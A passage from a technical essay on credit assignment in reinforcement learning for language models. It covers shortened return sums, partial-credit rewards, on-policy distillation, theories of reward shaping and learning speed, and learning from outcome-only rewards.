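With the faulty critic, $\lambda = 0$ gives a smaller mean squared error than $\lambda = 1$ only for batches of up to 11 trajectories. In larger batches, its fixed bias outweighs the noise it avoids. Using $\lambda = 0.9$, which shortens the sum less, gives a smaller error than $\lambda = 1$ for batches of up to about 310 trajectories, so the sum should be shortened less as the batch grows.

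Schulman and colleagues found a similar compromise in practice. In balancing a pole on a cart, the best results came from $\gamma$ between 0.96 and 0.99 and $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, they came from $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995 and $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. They found the bias at $\lambda = 0$ "prohibitively large". On a third task, in which the robot had to stand up, $\lambda = 0.96$ did about as well as $\lambda = 1$, so shortening the sum doesn't always help.

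On a long chain the potential gain is far larger. With an exact critic, $\lambda = 0$ and the best baseline, the first step of the 50-step chain has no noise left, and step 20 needs about 68 trajectories instead of 70,000. Step 50 still needs 56,000, because a critic doesn't make that step easier to reach. Per-step rewards produce roughly the same pattern across steps, but here the objective is still the probability of a correct answer.

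Such a critic is hard to get. The true value after a correct first step is about 0.000018, and estimating it from terminal rewards with an error no larger than the value itself takes about 56,000 attempts from that point. A critic can spread these attempts over many updates and generalize between similar problems, but it can't avoid them entirely. A potential from another source, such as a reference solution or a process reward model, can supply the missing information. Combining it with a shortened sum can reduce noise that no baseline can remove, but the potential's errors then become bias.

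Some language model developers have gone back to critics for long tasks. According to Zhang's *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Z.ai moved its GLM-5.2 model from group comparisons to a critic with token-level advantages because of long agent transcripts.

### Rewarding failed attempts

Per-step rewards can also reduce noise by changing the objective. If $S_j$ is the probability that the first $j$ steps are all correct, the per-step rule from Motwani and colleagues maximizes $S_1 + S_2 + \cdots + S_H$ instead of $S_H$. The two objectives have the same best policies if some policy can succeed every time, because both then reach their maximum only when every step is correct.

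When no policy is certain to succeed, the policy that gets the most steps right on average can differ from the one that gets the most answers right. Suppose a model can choose between two approaches to a 10-step problem. The first approach always gets the first nine steps right but gets the last one right only 10% of the time. The second gets the opening step right 30% of the time, and when it does, the other nine steps always succeed. The first approach averages 9.1 correct steps and the second only 3, yet the second produces three times as many correct answers. If each correct step earns a reward of 1, the second approach earns more on average only when the extra reward for a correct final answer exceeds 30.5, and this threshold differs from task to task.

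Fu and colleagues propose a reward with the same structure, called progressive point matching. A judge counts how many intermediate results from a reference solution an attempt has reached, and each segment earns the increase in the count. To avoid penalizing a correct solution that takes a shorter route, the method also counts a result as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it. Any correct final answer therefore earns full marks. Fu and colleagues prove that, with this rule, the best policies match those for a terminal reward, provided that some policy reaches the answer with certainty.

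Fu and colleagues point out that their reward matches potential-based shaping until the end of the trajectory, where a failed attempt keeps its potential. Resetting the potential to zero would guarantee that the best policies stay the same on every task. It would also give every failed attempt the same total, so total rewards would again provide no signal when every attempt in a group fails. Partial credit for failed attempts is useful on problems the model never solves, but it also changes the objective.

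The token limit can decide whether the condition holds. Fu and colleagues suggest three regimes. With a very small limit, the model can't finish, so the best it can do is collect partial credit. With a medium limit, it learns to guess early. With a large limit, the two objectives agree. On problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had never solved in 16 tries at 8,000 tokens, they trained one model with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and another with about 8,000, then tested both at 16,000. The model with the smaller limit did as well or better, although none of its training attempts had succeeded. The other model had learned to cut its reasoning short. So changing the objective doesn't necessarily make it worse, particularly if the model will later have a larger token limit.

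However, partial credit did poorly without a terminal reward for the answer. On synthetic word problems with 24 dependent quantities, success was 19.1% when training used the sum of the two rewards, 9.1% with the terminal reward alone and 6.3% with partial credit alone. The untrained model scored 5.7%. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to learning to format answers and finish within the token limit.

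### Crediting only the immediate reward

The shortest possible sum contains one reward, so each action gets credit only for its own step. This is the $\gamma = 0$ row of the discounting table. Fu and colleagues' turn-level estimator uses this one-reward sum with progress rewards, and their appendix shows how much of the gradient the estimator leaves out.

The mean gradient is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[D]$ when every turn receives the whole trajectory's partial credit, and to $\mathbb{E}[C]$, with the same constant, when each turn receives only its own credit. $C$ is again the number of points reached, and $D$ counts each of those points once for every step it required, including its own. On a 50-step chain with success probability 0.8 at each step, $\mathbb{E}[D]$ is 20 and $\mathbb{E}[C]$ is 4, so immediate credit captures a fifth of the gradient. The rest comes from each step's effect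 on later steps. For 50 independent subproblems, both expectations are 40, so immediate credit captures the whole gradient.

If all steps share one parameter, losing four fifths of the gradient only shortens the update, and a higher learning rate makes up for it. But if early and late steps need different skills, training neglects the early ones. Fu and colleagues' argument implies that the ratio $\mathbb{E}[D]/\mathbb{E}[C]$ grows at most with the logarithm of the number of points, so the neglect is limited. That limit assumes, as their model does, that progress never hurts, and it would not prevent the shortcut described above. Their language-model experiments also add the final outcome to every segment's reward, which restores some credit for long-term effects.

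Immediate-only credit has become common in on-policy distillation, a method in which a small student model writes a response and a stronger teacher model scores every token. The reward for a token is

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t),$$

which is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does. Maximizing the expected sum minimizes the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution over whole responses is from the teacher's. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the exact gradient uses the reward-to-go, but that modern implementations set the discount to zero.

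Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) explains in a side note that discounts above zero are "more mathematically correct" but did not improve performance in practice, so the lab chose zero for simplicity. With this setting, the lab raised an 8-billion-parameter student's score on the 2024 AIME from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. A discount of zero also makes it possible to train on unfinished responses, since each token's credit doesn't depend on later rewards.

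Other work focuses more on variance. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that, for a response of $T$ tokens, the worst-case variance bound grows as $T^4$ for the full reward-to-go sum and $T^2$ for immediate credit. In its toy experiment, larger discount factors generally gave noisier gradients. The bounds probably exaggerate the difference. If the noise in the rewards is independent, reward-to-go has $T(T+1)/2$ noise terms and immediate credit has $T$, which is still about 500 times fewer for 1,000 tokens.

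*Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that the cumulative reward introduces a length bias, because the expected reward at each token is never positive and longer responses therefore tend to accumulate larger penalties. This bias is a property of the objective, though, so an unbiased estimate has to reproduce it.

Setting the discount to zero changes the objective. Zhang's survey of distillation shows that the update from the immediate reward alone is an unbiased estimate for matching the teacher at the prefixes the student wrote, but generally a biased one for matching whole responses, because it ignores how a token changes what comes later. Zhang proposes applying GAE to the token rewards as a compromise, and presents this as a hypothesis to test.

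A theorem in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) helps explain why the bias may do little harm. It shows that in the best student for a weighted set of teachers, a token's probability at each prefix is proportional to a geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities times a value term that sums over all possible continuations. With a single teacher, the value term is 1 everywhere, so a student that can copy the teacher at every prefix reaches the same optimum with or without later rewards.

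With two teachers, the best student for whole responses can differ from the best student under immediate credit. Suppose both teachers give tokens A and B equal probability. After A, they agree on the next token. After B, one puts 90% on C and 10% on D, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the value term is 1 after A and 0.6 after B, so the best student for whole responses picks A 62.5% of the time. Under immediate credit, the best student picks A 50% of the time, because the later disagreement isn't counted. The two optima could also differ when a student is too small to copy its teacher.

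A teacher's token probabilities can also carry information about what comes later in a solution. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, ignoring that they melt. The teacher penalizes the tokens that begin the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from the text before it. The immediate reward therefore already includes some of the information a value function would provide. A reward based only on correctness lacks this information because it scores a true statement that leads nowhere as highly as one that makes the rest of the solution possible.

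## What shaping theory predicts about learning speed

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but that guarantee does not cover how quickly a learner finds it. Researchers have proposed several theories for predicting learning speed from properties of the reward. Most come from work on mazes, grids and games small enough for a computer to list every state.

### The reward horizon

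In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) define a task's reward horizon as the number of steps $h$ a learner must look ahead to identify the best next action from the rewards. Rewards from the next $h$ steps only have to be enough for this in the critical region, the states that the best policy can reach. A chain with only a terminal reward has a horizon equal to its length, and rewarding each correct step reduces it to 1.

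The definition also limits the noise. To tell a policy with mean return $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$ from one with mean $\mu_2$ and variance $\sigma_2^2$, a learner needs a number of samples proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}.$$

This is again a variance divided by a squared mean, but for the difference between two policies instead of a gradient. Laud and DeJong require this ratio to stay bounded.

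Their algorithm settles the policy one state at a time. At an unsettled state, it tries every possible policy for the next $h$ steps. After enough samples, it permanently assigns that state the first action of the best policy. It stops once enough consecutive episodes pass only through settled states.

The number of episodes grows exponentially with $h$ but only slightly faster than linearly with the size of the critical region, and it doesn't depend on the total number of states. Suppose a 50-step chain has two options at each step, and any error makes the chain fail. With only a terminal reward, the algorithm has to try $2^{50}$ sequences, about a quadrillion, to learn the correct first step. With an exact reward for each correct step, it needs at most 100 attempts in total, two per step.

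The bound also contains $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of reaching the rarest state in the critical region during learning. On a chain, $p$ rises as the algorithm learns the early steps, much as the frontier moves outward in the analysis by Motwani and colleagues.

Laud and DeJong tested the idea with ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that takes about 30 actions per episode. They gave the walker a shaping reward after every action, or the average of these rewards after every 5 or 15 actions. The walker took 1,400 episodes to first average 11 metres with a reward after every action, 2,700 with one every 5 actions, 4,500 with one every 15, and 7,000 without shaping. This order fits the theory, but giving the average instead of the sum also made the total shaping reward about 5 or 15 times smaller, so delay may not explain the whole difference.

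Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, identifies a shaping reward, the opportunity value, that gives any task a horizon of 1. It is potential-based shaping of the form $\gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, where the potential $V^*$ is the value of a state under the best policy. In a 100 × 100 grid with unreliable moves, learners with this reward came within a few hundred steps of the best performance after 2 million actions. Without shaping, the learner took about 19 million actions to find a policy that reached the goal in under 5,000 steps.

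Anyone who knows $V^*$ everywhere has almost solved the task, so Laud also tried using $V^*$ as the potential only at subgoals and giving all other states a low potential. With subgoals 10 steps apart, learning was still faster than without shaping, and it sped up further as the subgoals got closer together.

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) finds a similar pattern for value iteration, a planning method that makes repeated sweeps, each updating the value of every state from the states that can follow it. If only the goal gives a reward, the method needs as many sweeps as there are steps from the start to the goal. If subgoals also give rewards, it needs only as many sweeps as there are steps in the longest gap between them. In the paper's example maze, subgoal rewards reduce the number of sweeps from 8 to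 3.

The result requires subgoals that an agent can pass only once per episode. It also assumes that the agent can still reach the goal from every state, which isn't true after a fatal error in the reasoning chain. If different routes have different subgoals, the agent may settle on one that isn't the shortest.

Zhai and colleagues also trained a Q-learning agent on a small Pacman game, where it had to eat all the food without being caught by a ghost. The table shows how often it won.

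| Rewards besides winning and losing | After 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 per food pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 1 per pellet, 1 per move survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

The pellet reward mainly sped up learning, since the agent without it eventually caught up. With the survival reward, the agent mostly dodged the ghost and neglected the food.

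### Discarding states with a rough estimate of value

An optimistic learner assumes the best about actions it has rarely tried. It adds a bonus to their estimated values and then picks the highest estimate. Without further information, it may have to visit every state. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, show how a rough guess $\tilde V$ at the optimal value lets the learner skip many of them. The guess must satisfy

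$$V^*(s) \le \beta\,\tilde V(s)$$

at every state, for some factor $\beta \ge 1$. This makes $\beta\tilde V$ a ceiling on the true value. The learner caps its estimates at the ceiling and scales its exploration bonus by $\tilde V$.

If an action's immediate reward plus the upper bound on the next state's value is less than $V^*$ at the current state, the action can't be the best one, and the learner stops choosing it after a limited number of tries. The learner then also stops visiting states it can reach only through such actions.

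Gupta and colleagues bound the regret, which is the total reward lost over $N$ episodes compared with the best policy. Up to logarithmic factors, the main term is

$$H\,\beta\,\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{left}}|\,|A|\,N},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $|A|$ the number of actions and $|S_{\text{left}}|$ the number of states the learner can't discard. Without shaping, the bound contains all the states, and $H$ takes the place of $\beta\tilde V_{\max}$. A further term covers the cost of detecting bad actions. It grows only with the logarithm of $N$, but it is larger if the ceiling rules the bad actions out by a narrow margin.

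Gupta and colleagues tested the method in three mazes. It helped most in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and half of the maze leads away from the goal. It helped much less in a single corridor, because there was little to rule out. The cap on the estimates usually contributed more than the scaled bonus.

A poor guess requires a large $\beta$, which raises the ceiling until it no longer rules anything out. In the experiments, a $\beta$ of 1.2 or 1.5 made little difference, but very large values slowed learning. Learning slowed more in the corridors than in an open grid because few paths led to the goal. If the learner assumes too small a $\beta$, the ceiling can fall below the true value, and the learner may discard the best action. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried letting the learner choose $\beta$ during training. When the guess was reasonably good, this worked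 about as well as knowing $\beta$.

In these tests, the guess was the exact optimal value multiplied by random factors. The results show how accurate the guess must be for the method to work, but not how to get a guess that accurate for an unsolved problem.

### The action gap and the subjective discount

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, compare rewards that all have the same best policy. They use two measures:

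- The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best, assuming the best choices afterwards. A larger gap makes the best action easier to recognize.
- The subjective discount is the smallest discount factor at which the reward still favours the intended policy, provided that it also does so at every factor from there up to the task's own. A smaller value means that the learner needs less foresight.

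Their main example is a row of 60 states with the goal at the far end and a discount factor of 0.95. If only the goal gives a reward, its discounted value at the start is $0.95^{59}$, or 0.0485. A wasted move there reduces this value by 5%, so the action gap is 0.0024. If every step gives a reward of −1 instead, the gap is 0.0485, and Q-learning finds the goal much sooner.

More frequent rewards did not always speed up learning. Sowerby and colleagues placed subgoals with equal rewards at every third state. Q-learning was slower with these subgoals than with a step penalty and a reward at the goal, but it was much faster when the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal. They then gave every state its own reward. One set of these rewards, with a subjective discount of 0.21, led to fast learning. Another, which they chose for its near-zero action gap, did much worse.

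A low subjective discount was a good but inexact predictor of fast learning. In a small grid, intermediate values gave the best results.

### A chain that takes exponential time without a bonus

Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compares two sources of extra reward. One is a bonus for visiting states the agent has rarely seen. The other is a reward function that the agent learns during training, adjusting it so that it leads to more of the task's own reward. The test case is a row of states with $n_1$ states to the right of the start and $n_2$ to the left, where only leaving at the right end pays. Devidze proves the following costs for a simplified learner:

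| Extra reward | Steps to learn the best policy | With $n_1 = 20$, $n_2 = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | at least $2^{n_1-1}$ | 524,288 |
| Learned reward only | at least $2^{n_1-1}$ | 524,288 |
| Bonus only | $n_1(n_1+n_2+2)$ | 540 |
| Both | at most $n_1+n_2+2$ | 27 |

A learned reward alone doesn't help because the agent has nothing to learn it from until it first reaches the goal. The bonus helps the agent reach the goal, and the learned reward then reduces the remaining learning time from quadratic to linear.

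The exponential time comes from the simplified learner as well as the task. An agent that picks left or right at random each move can undo a wrong move by walking back. By the standard formula for random walks, it first reaches the goal after an average of $(n_1+1)(n_1+n_2+2)$ steps, or 567 here. On a reasoning chain where mistakes can't be undone, random choices do take exponential time, because 20 correct choices in a row happen about once in a million attempts.

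A bonus based on exact visit counts transfers poorly to a chain of reasoning in text. Every new piece of text is a state that the model has never visited, so the bonus is the same whether or not the text makes sense. The bonus would need to treat texts that represent the same progress as one state.

### The effective horizon, tested on real benchmarks

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, checked their theory against the results of widely used algorithms. They analyze a simple planner that chooses one action at a time. It tries every sequence of the next $d$ actions, completes each with $m$ random continuations, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. With $|A|$ actions, each choice requires $|A|^d\, m$ trajectories. They define the effective horizon $h$ by setting $|A|^{h}$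 equal to the smallest value of $|A|^d\, m$ for which the planner works.

In the simplest case, $d = 1$, the best action is the one that yields the most reward if the agent acts randomly afterwards. Laidlaw and colleagues computed whether this holds in 155 deterministic tasks from Atari games, Procgen and MiniGrid. They then ran PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, for 5 million steps on each task.

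| Best action after random play is optimal | PPO found the best policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded on 77% of the tasks with this property and 29% of the others. The effective horizon tracked PPO's sample complexity better than earlier bounds did, and it predicted the effects of both reward shaping and a pretrained starting policy. None of the earlier bounds in the comparison could predict both effects, because none depends on both the reward and the starting policy.

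In the 50-step chain with two options per step, a pretrained policy reaches the terminal reward far more often than a random one. After a correct first step, a random policy gets the other 49 right about once in 560 trillion attempts, while a model that is right 80% of the time does so about once in 56,000. With a reward for each correct step, the planner needs only one continuation per option, because the first step earns a reward if and only if it is correct.

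### When the immediate reward is enough

If the effective horizon can be that short, some rewards should make looking ahead unnecessary. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) prove that, for agents that see only part of their environment, always taking the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal under two conditions. First, any summary of the past that accounts for the reward must also contain whatever the agent has to remember. Second, potential-based shaping must not be able to improve on this policy.

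The proof again uses the opportunity value. Shaping with $V^*$ turns each immediate reward into the advantage under the best policy, so choosing the highest shaped reward is optimal. If this shaping brings no improvement, the original rewards were already good enough. The second condition therefore comes close to restating the conclusion, and checking it directly requires knowing the best policy. Malegaonkar and colleagues also point out that the theorem concerns planning, not how fast a training algorithm converges.

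Their experiments are more informative. An agent had to find an invisible path across a grid, and each wrong step sent it back to the start. Five types of neural network with memory trained under four rewards, here without any exploration bonus:

| Reward | Success rate across the five networks |
|---|---|
| Only for reaching the goal | 14–20% |
| Also for each step of progress | 26–75% |
| Also for re-entering known squares | 2–7% |
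| Also a small penalty for leaving the path | 0% |

None of the added rewards was meant to change the best policy. Malegaonkar and colleagues made the reward for known squares as frequent as the progress reward, so frequency doesn't explain the difference. With the penalty, the agents stopped exploring altogether and stayed on squares they knew to be safe.

Sowerby and colleagues recommend step penalties, which seems to contradict this, but in their row of states every move is penalized until the agent reaches the goal, so delay adds to the total penalty. On the invisible path, the agent can stay on known squares without any penalty.

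*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) gives the opposite case for language model agents. If the step score ranks a dead end above the action that leads to the reward, an agent that follows the score earns nothing, however large the reward, but one that looks one step further ahead chooses the right action.

A plausible score can also help on part of a task and hurt on the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning on Item-Compatibility Graphs for One-Dimensional Bin Packing* (2026) compares rewards for packing items into as few bins as possible. A per-step reward with the same objective as the terminal reward never did worse than the terminal reward. Adding a bonus for tightly packed bins reduced the gap from 11.88% to 10.47% on one family of problems. But over the whole benchmark, the gap with the bonus was 3.81%, worse than the 2.66% of a simple packing rule with no learning. The bonus is the increase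 in a potential, but nothing resets the potential at the end, so the bonus also changes the objective.

### Three graders on the same chain

A chain of three steps is enough to compare the conditions. Each step offers a correct and a wrong option, an error is final, and three correct steps earn a terminal reward of 1. A grader then adds 0.2 for certain steps:

- The helpful grader pays for each correct step up to the first error.
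- The uninformative grader pays for every step.
- The misleading grader pays for the first error and every step after it, perhaps because it likes confident shortcuts.

The best policy is the same in all three cases, because even the misleading grader gives at most 0.6 for going wrong, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

| Condition | Helpful | Uninformative | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward horizon | 1 | 3 | 3 |
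| Errors discarded, using the latest mark as $\tilde V$ | all | none | no valid $\beta$ |
| Smallest action gap | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Subjective discount | 0 | just above 0 | 0.64 |
| Success when always taking the best-paid next step | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Gain from a correct first step, later steps 50% reliable | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Gain from a correct first step, later steps 80% reliable | 1.13 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

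The last two rows apply the $d = 1$ test of Laidlaw and colleagues to two starting policies. The gain is the policy's expected reward after a correct first step minus its expected reward after an error.

All the conditions favour the helpful grader, and none favours frequent rewards for their own sake. They differ in whether they rank a misleading reward below an uninformative one. The reward horizon is 3 for both, because it measures only how far ahead the learner must look. The action gap and the test on the starting policy both distinguish between the two.

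For the misleading grader, the gain from a correct first step is $q^2 - 0.2(1+q+q^2)$, where $q$ is the reliability of each later step. The gain is positive only if $q$ exceeds 0.64, which is also the subjective discount. Reliability acts like a discount factor because the terminal reward is weighted by the model's probability of reaching it. Below 0.64, the true policy gradient makes a correct first step less likely, even though the best policy begins with one. The gradient can change sign if the later steps improve first, but the model has to keep taking correct first steps often enough to practise the later ones.

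On long chains, a much smaller error in the reward can push an ordinary model away from the best policy, even when that policy remains optimal under the reward. If the misleading grader gives only 0.01 per step on a 50-step chain, going wrong from the start yields 0.5, half the terminal reward. A correct first step then has the higher expected reward only if the model gets each later step right more than about 97.5% of the time.

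The uninformative grader is harmless only because every attempt has three steps, so its rewards always add up to the same total, which a baseline can remove. If the agent decides when to stop, the same reward favours long attempts. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes an agent for iPhone apps that learned to keep taking steps that looked correct instead of finishing its task. The fix was to discount the step rewards but not the terminal reward.

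### Exploration and gradient noise

Most of these theories describe a learner that starts with no knowledge and must discover where the rewards are. They measure learning speed by counting states, visits or action sequences. A language model rarely sees the same text twice, generalizes between similar texts, and begins with a policy that already gets many steps right. In many cases it can find correct answers, but too rarely to estimate the gradient well.

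The action gap shows how different the two problems are. On the 50-step chain with an undiscounted terminal reward, the gap is 1 at every step, equal to the whole reward, yet REINFORCE needs about 70,000 trajectories per update for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. The gap is calculated as if every later choice were perfect, but the gradient depends on the choices the model actually makes.

The contrast is even sharper for the opportunity value, which on this chain is 0 for a correct step and −1 for the first error. If training sums these rewards to the end of the trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final reward minus a baseline of 1. That baseline is far too high, because the current policy's value is only about 0.00001. Without another baseline, learning the first step takes about 20 billion trajectories instead of 70,000.

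If training credits each step only with its immediate opportunity value, the first step needs about 4. This estimate is biased, but its direction is still correct on this chain. A reward horizon of 1 therefore reduces gradient noise only if the training method also shortens the sum.

The effective horizon fits language models most closely, because it depends on the starting policy and accounts for how many random continuations must be averaged. On the 50-step chain, it reflects the same rare successes that make the gradient noisy. However, the evidence for it comes from deterministic games with 3 to 18 actions and at most 200 steps, whereas a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at each of thousands of positions.

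## Whether per-step feedback is needed at all

On a long chain, REINFORCE needs exponentially more trajectories with a terminal reward than with per-step rewards. This gap may be due to REINFORCE rather than to the terminal reward. The strongest argument for this view is a proof in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) that, with suitable data, a learner given only the total reward of each trajectory needs at most polynomially more trajectories than one given the reward for every step.

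### Recovering step rewards from totals

The theorem concerns offline learning, where a fixed policy has already collected the data and the learner can't collect more. Each trajectory $\tau$ comes with a total $R$, the sum of step rewards that the learner doesn't see. From a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, the learner picks the one whose totals fit best:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t) - R\Big)^2.$$

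It does this on half of the data, uses $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half, and passes the result to any algorithm that expects per-step rewards.

Suppose a test has 50 yes-or-no questions and the learner sees only the total score. Each score gives one linear equation in 50 unknowns, so after taking the same test about 50 times with random answers, the learner can work out every correct answer.

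In general, let $n$ be the number of trajectories. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimated value of a new policy is off by at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The number $C$, called the concentrability coefficient, measures how well the data cover the new policy. Let $d^{\pi}_t(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$. Then

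$$C = \max_{t,s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}_t(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}_t(s,a)}.$$

On the test, a perfect policy gives each correct answer with probability 1 and the random policy with probability 1/2, so $C = 2$. The same ratio for whole trajectories is $2^{50}$, about a quadrillion, because the random policy gets all 50 answers right with probability only $2^{-50}$. Earlier analyses of learning from totals often relied on this trajectory ratio, but Jia and colleagues show that the much smaller single-step ratio is enough.

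### The change of trajectory measure lemma

A fitted reward can have correct totals but be wrong at individual steps, for example 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at the next. A new policy might combine the steps differently, so that the errors no longer cancel. The lemma rules this out in four stages. Let $f(s,a)$ be the error of the fitted reward at one step.

1. Fix a state $s$ in the middle of the trajectory. Once the state is known, what happened before it is independent of what comes after it, so the variances of the earlier and later errors add up. If the total error is almost always near zero, both parts must be nearly constant: about $c(s)$ before the state and $-c(s)$ after it.
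2. A step from $s$ to $s'$ changes the accumulated error from $c(s)$ to $c(s')$. The error at that step is therefore about $c(s') - c(s)$.
3. Steps where this fails would often produce a large total error, so they must be rare in the data. The new policy takes any given step at most $C$ times as often as the data policy, so they are rare for it too.
4. On every other trajectory, the errors telescope and the total stays near zero.

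Changing the policy multiplies the mean squared total error by at most a constant times $H^3 C$. One factor of $H$ comes from adding up the rare failures over all steps, and the other two come from small errors accumulating along the trajectory.

The function $c$ behaves like a potential. The learner recovers the true step rewards up to approximately potential-based shaping, which is enough to find the best policy.

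A polynomial factor can still be large. For a comparable pair of algorithms, the bound for learning from total rewards is $H^3$ times the bound for learning from step rewards. At 50 steps this factor is 125,000, which is more than the 70,000 trajectories that REINFORCE needs for a ratio of 1 on the 50-step chain. Jia and colleagues suspect that the factor comes from their lemma, and leave open whether learning from totals requires that much more data.

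### The advantage as a step reward

If step rewards only have to be right up to a potential, a learner can also construct them. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy $\mu$ can serve as the step reward. The expected sum of $\mu$'s advantages along the trajectories of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\Big] = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the same policies are best. Summing Q-values doesn't guarantee this, because each Q-value includes the expected future reward, which the sum then counts again at every step.

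The counterexample has two steps. The first leads to state $b$ or $c$ and gives no reward. The second gives a reward of 1 or 0 at $b$, and 2/3 or 1/2 at $c$, depending on the choice made there. The reference policy $\mu$ goes to $b$ and always makes the worse final choice. The table gives the total rewards for a policy that makes the better final choice.

| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
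|---|---|---|---|
| Through $b$ | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through $c$ | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Q-values favour the route through $c$, which costs a third of the reward.

The guarantee for advantages holds only if the learner sums them to the end. The first step's advantage is 0 toward $b$ and 1/2 toward $c$, so a learner that credits each step only with its own advantage would also choose $c$. But in a deterministic setting such as text, the advantage is the original reward plus shaping with the potential $V^\mu$, so summing it to the end reduces noise no more than a baseline would. The learner doesn't need to sum if $\mu$ is the policy being trained, because each step's own advantage is then exactly the right credit for the policy gradient, but it has to re-estimate the advantages as the policy changes.

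A learner can estimate advantages from final rewards alone by continuing a partial solution several times and averaging the results. The policy $\mu$ that generates the continuations can be any policy, including one stronger than the policy under training. On the 50-step chain, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time goes from a correct first step to a correct solution about once in 56,000 tries, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time does so about once in 12.

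### Why the chain stays hard

The 50-step chain is still hard for a weak model. Its terminal reward depends on whether every step was correct, so it can be written as a sum of step rewards only if the state records whether an error has occurred. A perfect policy always finishes without an error, while a policy with $q = 0.8$ does so once in 70,000 attempts. The coefficient $C$ is therefore 70,000, as large as the ratio for whole trajectories. The theorem does not remove this exponential factor for either kind of reward.

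With fixed data, per-step rewards have the same problem. Only one in 56,000 trajectories reaches step 50 without an error, and no labels on the others can show what to do there. Per-step rewards help so much on the chain because a learner that improves its early steps gets further on its next attempts, which builds the coverage that the theorem assumes.

The theorem also allows any algorithm, and some use a rare success far better than REINFORCE does. If each step has only two options and the checker is exact, a learner can copy the first successful attempt, but it still has to find one.

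Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that when a language model's state is the whole text so far, the final state contains the entire trajectory, so coverage of states and actions is no easier to achieve than coverage of trajectories. Their result is therefore strongest where different histories lead to the same state, as in robotics.

### Learning online from outcomes alone

A learner that collects its own data could in principle build coverage without step rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that does this in some environments. It chooses the most optimistic combination of value function and reward function that fits the totals so far, and then tries the corresponding policy. The number of episodes needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy is at most on the order of

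$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d$ measures the size of the function classes, which must contain the true functions and satisfy a further consistency condition. The coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the smallest concentrability that one ideal data distribution could achieve against all policies. The bound is about $H$ times that of a similar algorithm with per-step rewards.

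In a 50-step chain with two options per step, a learner that can see whether it is still on track faces four combinations of state and action at each step, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 4. If it sees only its own past choices, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is $2^{50}$, and no algorithm can do well with a terminal reward because the task amounts to guessing a 50-digit binary password. A terminal reward is therefore enough on this chain only if the state already shows whether the learner is on track, which is itself a kind of per-step feedback.

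Fitting the rewards first, as the offline method does, can fail online. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the learner's choice at the second step yields a total reward of 0.40 or 0.39. An incorrect reward function predicts exactly 0.39 for the worse action but only 0.38 for the better one. A learner that settles on this function never tries the better action, so it never discovers the error. Fitting rewards and values together avoids this failure.

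Chen and colleagues also prove an exponential separation that doesn't come from length. Their task has only two steps and known transitions. The learner picks a direction $a$ from an exponentially large set, and a hidden direction $v$ determines the rewards:

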